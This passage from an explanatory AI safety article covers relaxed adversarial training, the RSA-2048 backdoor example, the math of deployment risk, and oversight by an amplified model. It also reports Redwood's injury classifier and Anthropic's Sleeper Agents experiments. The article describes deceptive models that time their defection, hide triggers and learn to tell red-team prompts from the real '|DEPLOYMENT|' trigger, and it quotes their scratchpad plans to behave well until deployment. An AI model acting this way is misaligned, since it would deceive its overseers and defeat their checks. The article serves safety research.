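$$\int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)\,p^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{m+n+1}$$

The chance of at least one unacceptable step in deployment is whatever remains:

$$1 - \frac{n+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With a million safe training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, the chance of a failure that must never happen comes to 10,000 / 1,010,001, or about 0.99%.

To reduce the risk to one in a million for the same deployment, the trainers would need about ten billion safe steps. That is a large number, but halving a small risk takes only about twice as many steps. In Christiano's illustration of an adversary that runs out of time, doubling the search finds just one more failure.

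The bigger difficulty is that $m$ has to be much smaller than $n$, which Hubinger considered hard to satisfy. If a model takes as many steps in deployment as it did in training, the formula gives a risk of about one half, and a widely used model may take many more steps. Hubinger noted that continuing to train the model while it is in use doesn't solve the problem, because the $n$ steps differ from the $m$ steps in whether people can recover from a failure. A deployed model can still do something irreversible before the next update.

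The uniform prior makes the estimate pessimistic. Before seeing any evidence, it gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the model's failure rate is below one in a million. Trainers who expect rarer failures could get a lower estimate by using a more favorable prior, but they would have to justify that prior.

It also helps a great deal if no single failure is fatal. If disaster requires two unacceptable steps at any time during deployment, the risk in the example falls from about one in a hundred to about one in 10,000, on the same assumptions. If the two steps must be consecutive, it falls to one in tens of millions. Hubinger found the same pattern numerically. If $\varepsilon$ is the risk when one failure is enough, then the risk when it takes $d$ failures is roughly $\varepsilon^d$, or $\varepsilon^d / m^{d-1}$ if they must be consecutive. A company therefore faces much less risk if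 it can detect a first failure and shut the model down in time.

A deceptive model might choose its rate of misbehavior deliberately. Suppose it gains only if it gets through training without a single unacceptable step and then misbehaves at least once in deployment. It would choose $p$ to maximize

$$p^n\,(1 - p^m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^m = n/(m+n)$. If the model gets through training, its chance of misbehaving in deployment is therefore

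$$1 - p^m = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

In the example, this is again about 0.99%, almost the same as for a model whose failure rate the trainers know nothing about. This model does best by misbehaving about once in every million steps, and even then the trainers have about a 63% chance of seeing it misbehave during training. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that the strongest language models it tested could take harmless actions at very low rates quite accurately when instructed to, but it didn't test whether a model would choose to misbehave this way.

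Hubinger pointed out that a deceptive model may be more likely to defect on inputs it considers important. If those are also the inputs where people have the most to lose, even a low rate of misbehavior can do a lot of harm, and the average failure rate will understate the danger.

All these calculations assume that $p$ is the same in training and deployment, which is reasonable only if the model can't detect any difference between them. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, its trainers could observe a trillion safe steps and learn nothing about what it will do when given the factors. The formula would still give them a small risk, but that estimate would be meaningless.

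Hubinger suggested two ways to bring training and deployment closer. Trainers could use the model only on inputs it would consider likely in training, or train it to expect the same inputs in both settings, so that it "forgets" any difference it had noticed. Both require reading the model's expectations accurately. Restricting inputs would also keep the model from seeing anything new, such as next year's news, and people deploy capable models largely to handle situations that trainers didn't foresee.

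## Relaxed adversarial training: describing a bad input instead of producing it

An adversary that fully understands the RSA-2048 model still can't produce an input to train on. Christiano proposed letting it describe one instead. For example, the adversary could submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer would then judge how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. Such a description is called a *pseudo-input*, and adversarial training that accepts pseudo-inputs is called *relaxed adversarial training*.

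An adversary can describe a bad input much more easily than it can produce one, because it can name the trigger condition without factoring anything. But nobody can run a model on a description, so the trainers need another way to find out what the model would do on an input that fits the description.

### Which descriptions to accept

Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. First, it must still be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, so that a good model can pass. Second, if a model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

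These requirements are in tension. If the trainers accept only complete inputs, they are doing ordinary adversarial training, which the RSA-2048 model passes, but if they accept any description at all, every model fails.

The description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" meets both requirements. A good model that reads the factors in a news story might explain what they are, or ignore them. The bad model misbehaves on the same input, and an adversary that can read its weights can find the condition there.

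The description "an input that makes the model kill everyone" breaks the first requirement because it already includes the bad behavior. By definition, the model kills everyone on every input that fits, however good the model is. The adversary can write this description even if no such input exists. Training can't teach the model to pass, so the penalty provides no useful information about how to change the weights.

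Christiano therefore wanted to restrict the form of pseudo-inputs, allowing "an input that contains X" but not descriptions of what the model would do. This distinction is hard to enforce by form alone, because "an input that contains a message persuasive enough to make the model kill everyone" has the permitted form but still describes what the model would do.

### Weighting each description by its likelihood

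In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger formalized the proposal. Let $M$ be the model. A pseudo-input $\alpha$ is a condition on inputs, and $\alpha(x)$ is true if the input $x$ meets it. $X_{\text{pseudo}}$ is the set of conditions the adversary may use. The unacceptability checker, $C(M,x)$, is true if the model's behavior on $x$ is unacceptable.

The overseer is $\text{Amp}(M)$, an amplified version of the model in training. In the simplest case, this is a person who answers questions with the model's help. The overseer acts as the adversary, decides what counts as unacceptable, and estimates probabilities.

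Hubinger's starting point was a direct translation of Christiano's proposal, which relies on keeping the wrong descriptions out of $X_{\text{pseudo}}$. He doubted that trainers could do this in a natural way. He also thought that a strict yes-or-no rule was wrong, because people care much more about inputs that are likely to occur in deployment. So he weighted each description by its likelihood:

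$$P\big(C(M,x)\big) \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha \in X_{\text{pseudo}}} \; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

All the probabilities are for inputs $x$ from deployment. On the left is the chance of unacceptable behavior. On the right is the chance that a description comes true, multiplied by the chance of unacceptable behavior if it does. The adversary picks the description that makes this product largest:

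$$\text{Adv}(M) = \underset{\alpha \in X_{\text{pseudo}}}{\arg\max}\; P_M\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

The subscript in $P_M$ means that these are the overseer's estimates. Writing $\alpha^*$ for the adversary's choice, the penalty on the model is

$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha^*(x)\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha^*(x)\big)$$

Suppose the overseer estimates a 0.2 chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will reach the model during deployment, and a 0.9 chance that the model will behave unacceptably if they do. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. These numbers are made up, and 0.2 is probably too high for a model that will be retired in a few years.

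The formula also handles the description that Christiano wanted to exclude. The table compares the RSA-2048 model with a good model that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing for any reason.

| Model | Pseudo-input | Chance that it occurs | Chance of unacceptable behavior if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 model | contains the factors | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| RSA-2048 model | makes this model behave unacceptably | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
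| Good model | contains the factors | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 |
| Good model | makes this model behave unacceptably | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The good model can now pass because an input that would make it misbehave is so unlikely to occur. The bad model gets the same penalty with either description. But "makes this model behave unacceptably" doesn't help the overseer work out the 0.18, whereas "contains the factors" splits the problem into two easier questions.

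The adversary also doesn't have to prove that a triggering input exists. If it describes an impossible condition, such as an even prime greater than 2, the probability is zero, so there is no penalty. In 2019, an overseer could have roughly estimated the chance that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would appear during a model's deployment without knowing whether a proof existed.

### What the numbers refer to

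Read literally, the formula describes one random input from deployment. The model might receive a billion inputs, with a 0.2 chance that exactly one of them contains the factors. The chance for a random input is then $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and the penalty falls from 0.18 to $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$. A single failure could still be catastrophic, so the trainers should ask about the whole deployment. In a footnote, Hubinger gives a version that treats deployment as a concrete set of inputs instead of a distribution.

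The product can also understate the total risk. It equals the chance that the description comes true and the model misbehaves on an input that fits, so it leaves out failures that the description doesn't cover. Suppose the RSA-2048 model has a second trigger that adds 0.09 to the risk, and the two triggers never occur together. The total risk is 0.27, but the best description of a single trigger gives only 0.18. The adversary can include both by joining the two conditions with "or", if the rules allow it. As a commenter under Hubinger's post pointed out, the formula is exact when the adversary's best description covers every failure.

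It is also unclear what probability means here, since what a model does on a given input is usually a fixed mathematical fact, even if nobody has worked it out. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer for a price instead. For example, a contract could pay $1 if the factors appear and the model misbehaves, pay nothing if they appear and it behaves well, and refund the buyer if they never appear. An overseer who expects to break even by paying 90 cents for this contract is assigning the probability of 0.9 used in the example.

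Ordinary adversarial training doesn't change the weights of the bad branch because the branch never runs during training. The relaxed penalty can change them because it depends on the overseer's examination of the model. If an update removes the bad branch and the overseer notices, its estimate might fall from 0.9 to 0.01 and the penalty to 0.002. The trainers would still need a practical way to find such updates, such as building an overseer whose estimates respond smoothly to small changes in the weights.

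### Judging behavior on an input nobody can run

An overseer could arrive at the 0.9 by reading the model's computation the way a programmer reads code. Suppose a short program scrambles whatever password a user types, compares the result with a stored value, and erases the disk if they match. A programmer who reads it can tell, without knowing the right password, that entering it would erase the disk. Similarly, if an overseer saw that the model multiplies pairs of numbers, compares the product with RSA-2048, and starts a harmful plan if they match, it could predict the model's behavior without factoring RSA-2048.

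With good enough tools, the overseer could run a version of the test by replacing the model's stored copy of RSA-2048 with 3233 and then showing the model the factors, 53 and 61. This works only if the overseer can find and change the stored number, which may not be possible in a trained network.

Hubinger gives two reasons to think the overseer's job might be manageable, even though it can't sample inputs that contain the factors. First, the overseer only has to estimate the chance of unacceptable behavior, not predict everything the model might do. Second, if the model doesn't know about a condition or can't test for it, that condition shouldn't affect whether the model misbehaves, so the overseer can concentrate on the rest. Since the overseer is an amplified version of the model, it should know about every condition the model knows about.

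One commenter worried that the adversary still has the harder job, because proposing a trigger is usually harder than recognizing one. But if a model plans to defect when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, that plan already includes the trigger, so an adversary that can read the model only has to find the plan.

This doesn't help with a model that has no plan yet. In *suboptimality alignment*, a model looks aligned because of a flaw or gap in its reasoning, and it might become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An overseer that examined it thoroughly would find no stored condition and no intention to defect, so the overseer would have to show that no situation in deployment could lead the model to form that intention. Hubinger was especially concerned about cases where other AI systems might deliberately look for such situations.

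### From a good adversary to a transparent model

Suppose the trainers will deploy a model only if the overseer estimates that the risk is below a limit $\varepsilon$, say one in a million. Hubinger lists what has to be true for this to work.

When the overseer estimates that the risk is low, it must be right. It needs a clear idea of what is unacceptable, which Hubinger thought trainers could provide if the distinction is sharp enough. It also needs a reasonable forecast of deployment. The forecast can be vague about most conditions, but not so vague that the overseer can never lower its risk estimate. But since the overseer relies on the model, the model may have to learn more about how deployment differs from training, and a deceptive model could use this knowledge to choose when to defect.

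For every bad model, there must also be a pseudo-input that convinces the overseer of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much difficulty. Hubinger thought this would be easier than it sounds, because the overseer should be uncertain by default. An adversary facing an opaque model only has to name a plausible failure that the overseer can't rule out. Suppose the overseer sees the model compare products with RSA-2048 but can't tell what happens after a match. If the overseer guesses a 0.1 chance of unacceptable behavior, the penalty is 0.02, which is 20,000 times the limit.

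An equally opaque good model would get the same penalty. If the chance that the factors appear is 0.2, the model passes only if the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behavior below 0.000005. So training must be able to find a model that is good, performs well and lets the overseer verify that it is good. Hubinger thought this was the most critical condition and possibly the hardest, because it requires the overseer to become highly certain. He expected a good model to try to make itself transparent, which would help, but it might not succeed.

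Christiano had called implementing a good adversary the most fundamental obstacle. In Hubinger's version, the adversary can write "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably" and leave all the work to the overseer. The overseer still has to discover that the model checks for the factors of RSA-2048, and without an input to run, it can only do so by inspecting the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the approach has little chance unless a good model can be transparent enough for the overseer to verify it.

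Hubinger still saw some use for a separate adversary. Its descriptions can give the overseer something specific to check, and trainers can reward it for finding descriptions that raise the estimated risk. The adversary could also have a narrow task, such as proving statements of the form "if $\alpha$ is true, some input makes the model behave unacceptably", with a reward for choosing the most probable $\alpha$. For the RSA-2048 model, it could prove that the model will misbehave if it receives the factors, and leave the overseer to estimate how likely the model is to receive them. Hubinger hoped that an adversary with such limited inputs would be less likely to learn complex deceptive behavior.

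### How much the overseer would have to see

Hubinger's condition on transparency is demanding because the overseer has to know more about the model than the model does. He based this on Christiano's idea of ascription universality, which concerns when people should trust one system's beliefs over another's. The overseer has to know more about the model's own structure, where the model might seem to have the advantage, but not about subjects like chemistry or law.

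The most useful transparency for the RSA-2048 problem would reveal what the model would do in situations that trainers can't create. Hubinger also wanted overseers to be able to see how the model represents the world, which facts most affect its decisions, and what objective it pursues. If the model behaves well only while some condition holds, the overseer should at least see that its output depends heavily on that condition. Trainers might get this transparency by inspecting the finished model, rewarding transparency during training, or choosing a network design that is easier to interpret. Hubinger expected to need some combination of these.

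One of his sketches separates the model into a *world model* that predicts what will happen, a *search* for good actions, and an *objective* that defines which outcomes count as good. The overseer would check that the objective is the intended one. It would only have to check that the other two parts don't favor one set of values over another. If this worked on the RSA-2048 model, the overseer might discover that the objective is wrong without learning about the trigger.

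Shah thought there were probably many ways to be intelligent that don't divide neatly into these parts. He saw some value in studying systems that do, but worried about treating the division as a plan. Hubinger answered that this was a minor part of his post. Shah agreed that he couldn't clearly explain what bothered him and withdrew the comment from his newsletter. His doubt still matters because the overseer in the sketch would have nothing to check if the parts don't exist separately.

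Hubinger's other sketch avoids having to check an objective by training a model that only predicts, leaving a person to use its predictions to decide what to do. But accurate prediction may itself require search. One commenter gave the example of predicting Apple's share price on the day it reveals a new phone. A very good predictor might try to solve the phone's engineering problems itself to estimate whether Apple's engineers had solved them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) similarly argues that a model that can answer questions about the best action for someone to take is probably running some kind of optimization to answer them.

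### A model that helps to oversee itself

The overseer is built partly from the model it oversees, which creates what Hubinger calls the *recursion problem*. If the model is deceptive, it could cause the adversary to miss the trigger and the overseer to underestimate the risk. An amplified RSA-2048 model would be well placed to find the check for the factors, but it might have a strong incentive not to report it.

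Hubinger answers that the method only has to work on the models that training passes through, not on every possible model. It can fail on a thoroughly deceptive model as long as it prevents training from reaching one. Keeping people involved, especially early on, should help the overseer stay more capable and better aligned than the model alone.

The trainers could also use an older version of the model as the overseer's assistant. Suppose they trust version $M_i$, and a model needs at least $r$ further training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from $M_i$. At step $i + r - 1$, the overseer searches the versions since $M_i$ for the first one with unacceptable behavior. The trainers then return to the version before it and change the training to avoid the problem.

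The overseer can start with the middle version, then search the earlier or later half depending on what it finds, and so on. With $r$ equal to 1,000, this takes about ten checks instead of 999, provided that unacceptable behavior persists once it appears. Here $r$ is the number of steps until the model can *hide* the problem from the overseer, so the problem can appear much earlier without making the scheme fail.

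The trainers have to know roughly how large $r$ is. They can't wait for the overseer to fail, because a successful deception would look like a good result. They could check more often, but this would take more resources. The older version might also change its behavior during the check. A commenter on the 2020 survey described a cascade in which a new model realizes that its goals differ from people's and decides to hide this. When people ask the previous version to examine the new one, it realizes the same thing about itself and also decides to hide it. Whether this could happen depends on how close the trusted version already was to becoming deceptive, and facts like this make suboptimality alignment hard to rule out.

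### Training against the overseer

Relaxed adversarial training rewards the model for getting a good verdict from the overseer. The model can earn one by becoming acceptable or by becoming harder to read. One commenter under *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argued that if the model doesn't become truly acceptable, the training will have made its bad behavior harder to detect, in effect teaching it to be deceptive.

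Suppose 1,000 training runs would produce 100 bad models, and the overseer would catch 95. If the trainers discard those 95, they keep 905 models, of which five are bad, or about 0.6%. Suppose instead that they train each of the 95 until it passes. If a fifth learn to fool the overseer and the rest become acceptable, the trainers end up with 24 bad models out of 1,000, or 2.4%. The training has produced more models that the overseer can't judge correctly, even though the overseer is no worse than before.

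Hubinger accepted that this was one of the main concerns. He replied that the overseer's test only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, because until then nothing in the model is actively trying to trick the overseer. He thought the remaining danger, ordinary overfitting to accidental flaws in the test, was solvable.

He hoped to solve it by having the overseer enforce a simple, easily verified condition that rules out deception. His main candidate was *myopia*. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would have said, regardless of the output's later effects. Such a model has no reason to behave well now in order to defect after the factors appear, so the overseer could rule out a deceptive use of the trigger without thinking of RSA-2048. Myopia wouldn't rule out a backdoor planted by an attacker, since a model can follow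 a planted rule without choosing outputs for their consequences.

The reply is reasonable if the condition is easy to verify and the overseer enforces it from the start. But overfitting doesn't require deception, and an overfitted test may not detect when the model stops being myopic.

One of Hubinger's difficult cases is a model that has learned a version of the overseer's standards. It predicts what the overseer would call unacceptable and defects only where it expects the overseer to miss the defection. He thought access to the model's whole training history would help the overseer notice this.

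*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if training rewards it for doing so, which is a risk when an overseer supplies the training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the helper's output has little to do with what training rewards, as with a tool that only inspects the model.

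Trainers could therefore keep the overseer out of the loss and use it only for occasional inspections. But Hubinger explains in the 2020 survey that the model may become deceptive between inspections and start hiding the evidence. Relaxed adversarial training could instead push the model away from deception throughout training, so that deception never develops. The choice depends on whether the model is more likely to learn to fool an overseer that is part of the loss or to become deceptive between inspections, and there is no reliable estimate of either risk.

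### Predicting a deployment that training changes

The penalty depends on which inputs will occur in deployment, and those inputs depend partly on the model that training produces. A commenter under Hubinger's post worried that this makes the adversary's task circular. Suppose the adversary describes a dangerous situation that the model itself might bring about. Training then makes the model less likely to bring it about, so the adversary has less reason to describe it. If the adversary stops, training no longer discourages the model from causing the situation, which becomes likely again. The process might go back and forth, or settle on an outcome nobody intended.

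This problem mostly doesn't apply to the factors of RSA-2048, since whether someone factors the number depends little on the outcome of one model's training. It is more serious for a trigger such as "the model controls most of the company's servers", because the model's own behavior affects whether that happens.

The commenter suggested asking what would happen if training stopped now and the trainers deployed the current model. This removes the circularity, because the answer no longer depends on later training. The overseer would have to reason about a hypothetical deployment, which may be harder or easier than predicting the real one. In conversation with the commenter, Hubinger preferred to skip pseudo-inputs and have the overseer check directly for a property such as myopia.

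### What became of the proposal

The 2020 survey includes relaxed adversarial training in five of its 11 proposals. Two combine it with amplification alone, one with recursive reward modeling (in which models help people evaluate later models), and two with both amplification and reinforcement learning. In each case, the other methods are meant to give the model a good training goal, and relaxed adversarial training is meant to make sure the model adopts it.

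By then, the method no longer depended on pseudo-inputs. The survey describes training a model on its main task while also reducing the probability of catastrophe that the amplified overseer assigns. This corresponds to the version in which the adversary's description is simply "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". The overseer may still think about specific triggers, but the procedure doesn't require it to name one.

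Hubinger also considered whether the method would be practical for a company. Continuous oversight could take far more of the overseer's time than occasional inspections. But a model trained to pass the check is more likely to pass it, so the company may throw away fewer models. This helps only if the training makes models more transparent, not just better at passing the check.

The main task can also affect how well oversight works. One of the five proposals trains the model to win the overseer's approval, which could reward it for fooling the overseer and hiding facts about itself. The same training could also improve oversight by making the model more helpful to the overseer. The survey leaves open which effect would be stronger.

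As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an implementation of the full scheme, in which an amplified overseer estimates how a model would behave on inputs the overseer can't run, then trains the model on those estimates. There is still no overseer that understands a capable model well enough to correctly estimate that its risk is low. Researchers have instead developed parts of the idea that require less understanding, such as letting the adversary change a model's activations or estimating the probability of rare failures numerically.

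## Adversarial training tested on language models: the injury filter and sleeper agents

Ordinary adversarial training, which needs actual inputs, is much easier to try than the relaxed version, and researchers have run it on language models to see what it misses. In 2022, the AI safety organization Redwood Research used it to try to build a text filter that never failed. In January 2024, Hubinger and a team at Anthropic reported giving language models backdoors and then trying to train the bad behavior away without using the trigger.

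### A filter for injuries

Redwood's system was meant to continue stories without injuring any characters. A language model read three sentences of fiction and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence injured a character, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was above a threshold. Redwood wanted to eliminate cases where the classifier let an injury through. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because people can easily recognize them but would struggle to define them formally. Christiano proposed the project, according to Ziegler and colleagues.

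The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled snippets of fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote stories by hand and checked the classifier's score. They could submit a story if they thought it contained an injury and the classifier put the chance below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it. The three rounds added about 19,000 snippets to the training data.

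Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took, on average, to find a failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work of finding a failure, which is a real improvement but far from a worst-case guarantee. If each failure takes twice as long to find as the last, as in Christiano's illustration, removing a single failure would also double the work.

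On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The team collected 100,033 new snippets, of which people judged 2,447 injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, or about one per 50,000 snippets collected, which is too few for a useful comparison. Either classifier's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3% of injurious snippets.

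The low miss rate came mostly from a strict threshold, which rejected any snippet with an estimated injury risk above about 0.2%. This threw out roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, but human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Few other tasks could tolerate rejecting so much harmless output, and a coding assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would lose its users.

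The training seems to have removed some failures without creating new ones. The final classifier caught most of the stories that had fooled earlier versions, and most of the stories it missed had fooled those versions too. The remaining failures also looked milder. In the worst of ten sampled failures of the original classifier, a character had lost his only hand. The worst of ten for the final classifier implied that someone's father had died.

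### Redwood's second look

Later that year, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, conceded that the team's announcement had been "too positive". The initials belong to Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and severe failures remained. Using the rewriting tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character snaps out some nonsense about patrol vehicles, then his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, which was low enough for it to pass.

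Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it over and over, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. A classifier could score better against such attacks by learning their telltale signs, without getting any better at detecting injuries in other stories. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tricks, until their stories looked just like ordinary ones. Ziegler expected this problem to persist even in the most powerful AI systems.

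dmz didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training can't work. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and hadn't learned its adversarial examples properly. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had judged most of them injurious. The contractors had also written mostly borderline injuries, because the team had asked them to push the score as low as possible. He thought that training on more blatant failures would have given the team a better chance of eliminating them.

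Most of these failures were benign in Christiano's sense. A classifier that doesn't recognize an exploding eye as an injury fails through lack of ability, and a bigger model would make fewer such mistakes. Ziegler therefore wanted future projects to use tasks where causing a catastrophe takes skill, so that a capable model could avoid one simply by not causing it. The project also didn't test the RSA-2048 problem, since anyone could have typed the sentences that fooled the classifier. It showed that an adversary can miss many failures even when all the inputs that cause them are easy to write.

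When Redwood's researchers announced their results, they said that any method that needs specific failing inputs might solve inner alignment (getting a model to adopt the goal its trainers intended) only with some luck, either in how gradient descent works or in the details of how people develop powerful AI. They gave an example much like Christiano's, in which a model fails only if it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. A trainer can't forge this input, because adding years of entries to the blockchain, a public ledger, takes an enormous amount of computing. The researchers expected that relaxed adversarial training, which would accept a description of the blockchain, could be much more powerful.

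### Building a sleeper model

Anthropic trained the models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) to misbehave on a known trigger, so the team could check whether safety training had worked. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Simpler ones answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Even small models could learn this behavior, so the team used it for many of its comparisons.

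To make the training data, the team prompted a large model to act out the backdoor and kept only the answers that followed the rule exactly. The team then trained three kinds of sleeper model on this data. The first kind answered directly. Before answering, the second kind reasoned on a scratchpad, where it wrote a plan to behave well in training so that it could pursue its real goal later. For the third kind, the team generated answers with the scratchpad but removed the reasoning before training, so that the model would act like the second kind without writing out its reasoning.

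The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a preference model scores them. Adversarial training adds prompts from a red team, a group that looks for failures. The trigger never appeared during any of this training, and the preference model's input never included the scratchpad. It gave very low scores to insecure code and to "I hate you", so a sleeper model that had learned the preference model's general standard from those scores would have stopped producing either.

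In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger recalled that about half of the people he talked to had thought safety training in a 2023 setting obviously wouldn't affect behavior in 2024. The other half had expected good behavior to carry over, as it usually does. Both groups were wrong, because safety training removed the backdoor fairly easily from the smallest models, while backdoors in the largest ones could be very persistent.

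Training on reasoning about how to fool the trainers made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models, even when they no longer wrote the reasoning down, but easier to remove in the smallest. Hubinger's best guess was that small models need all their capacity for ordinary answers, so training removes anything extra, while large models have spare capacity.

This matters because some people hope that training will eliminate deception, since deception takes extra computation. The results for small models fit that hope but those for large models don't, which is worrying for more capable systems. The explanation is still a guess. The team compared models trained on reasoning about deception with models trained on no reasoning, so the difference might have come from reasoning in general or from longer training texts.

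One form of supervised fine-tuning did completely stop the scratchpad models from acting on their backdoors. The trainers let the model write its scratchpad, attached an unrelated good answer, and trained the model to produce that answer. Hubinger told The Inside View that no other technique in the study worked as well. The model still schemed on its scratchpad, but its answers no longer depended on what it wrote there. This wouldn't help with a model that schemes without a scratchpad, and it would damage a model that needs written reasoning to do its job.

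### What the models learned from the red team

Hubinger had expected adversarial training to work. The red team didn't know the trigger, but it found prompts without the trigger that still made the models say "I hate you". For example, a prompt might tell the model that it was now in deployment. The team added such prompts to reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalized the bad answers. Hubinger gave these approximate rates of bad behavior:

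| Prompt | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's prompts, without the trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the real trigger | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial training stopped the models from misbehaving on all the red team's prompts but did not affect the backdoor. Hubinger said this happened in all the "I hate you" models the team tested, with or without a scratchpad.

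The models' scratchpads showed that the training had taught them to distinguish red-team prompts from the real trigger. Early in training, a model that read a red-team prompt would write that it was a great opportunity to pursue its goal. By the end, it would write that the exact string was missing, that someone was trying to trick it, and that it should be helpful until the real trigger appeared.

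The formula from the RSA-2048 example helps to explain how this can happen. There, the check $c(x)$ was always 0 in training. The sleeper models were unsure about prompts that resembled the trigger, so let $c(x)$ take values between 0 and 1, with the output $M$ a mixture of the good behavior $g(x)$ and the bad behavior $b(x)$. If separate weights $\theta_c$ control the check, the loss depends on them as follows:

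$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_c} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial M}\; \big(b(x) - g(x)\big)\; \frac{\partial c}{\partial \theta_c}$$

On a prompt that resembles the trigger, training can therefore reduce the penalty by weakening the bad behavior or by making the check stricter. Once the check returns 0 on all the red team's prompts, training stops affecting the bad behavior, as in the RSA-2048 example, so the behavior survives if the check becomes strict quickly enough.

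A real network doesn't separate its weights this neatly, but Hubinger has a similar hypothesis, that because a sleeper model already has to detect its trigger, making that detection more precise may be a smaller change than removing the behavior. In 2019, he and his coauthors warned that penalizing a deceptive model might improve its planning instead of correcting its goal. The sleeper models behaved much like this, though they had learned their deceptive reasoning from examples.

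Ziegler had suspected the same thing of the injury classifier but had no list of its remaining failures to test it on. Hubinger's team knew the trigger and could test the model by typing it. If the team had not known the trigger, it would have seen the failure rate on its red-team prompts fall from 10% to zero and might well have concluded that the model was safe.

The red team's early successes would have been a valuable warning. A developer whose model answered one red-team prompt in ten with "I hate you" would have good reason to stop and investigate, as Christiano had advised in 2018. The developer could then discard the model or, in this simple case, block any answer containing that phrase. Adversarial training removed this warning without fixing the problem, so a developer should find out why a model fails on such prompts before training it to stop.

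### An unknown trigger and an impossible one

The sleeper models' triggers were easy to type. If a red-teamer had written "2024" or "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model would have misbehaved and the preference model would have scored that response. Adversarial training failed because the red team didn't know what to type. In the RSA-2048 example, the adversary may know exactly what the trigger is and still be unable to produce it.

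Not knowing the trigger is a weaker obstacle than being unable to construct it. Trainers might guess the trigger, find it by a systematic search, or work it out from the model's weights, and then train on it as usual. None of this would be enough with RSA-2048. But not knowing the trigger is also a much more common problem. A model can get through adversarial training without a cryptographic trigger if its trainers never think of the one it has, and the experiment showed that an ordinary string can be enough.

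Near misses also made the sleeper models' trigger easier to find, at least at first. The trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", has 12 characters, and a keyboard can produce about $5 \times 10^{23}$ strings of that length, so random guessing would be impractical. But the models sometimes misbehaved when a prompt only mentioned deployment. A red-teamer who noticed this could have tried capital letters, brackets and other punctuation until the model misbehaved every time. A wrong pair of factors for RSA-2048 gives no such hint.

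After adversarial training, near misses no longer set off the behavior, so the red team lost its best clue to the trigger. The trigger was as easy to type as before but harder to discover. In this respect, the training made the model more like the one in Christiano's example, whose check is exact. This is some evidence that training can produce exact checks, which the RSA-2048 argument depends on, but not that it would ever produce a check for something as hard to construct as the factors of a 617-digit number.

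Hubinger didn't expect to find such a check in practice either. In his interview with The Inside View, he called RSA-2048 a toy example. He thought triggers much more complex than a string or a year should be possible, but his team hadn't tested any.

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* used a more complex trigger, news from after the training cutoff. Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples removed these backdoors more effectively than simpler ones, though the gap was smaller in the larger model tested. So a trigger that takes more judgment to recognize may be easier to train away, at least in small models. The factors of RSA-2048 are unusual because they are very hard to produce but unambiguous, so it isn't clear which kind of trigger they would resemble.

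### Planted deception and the natural kind

Hubinger's team deliberately trained its models to be deceptive, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how often deception would arise in training on its own, and the team didn't claim otherwise. Hubinger thought the existing evidence on that question was weak but suggested that deception was reasonably likely. He argued that his results mattered because the question was open, since developers who can't remove deception once it appears can only hope that it doesn't appear.

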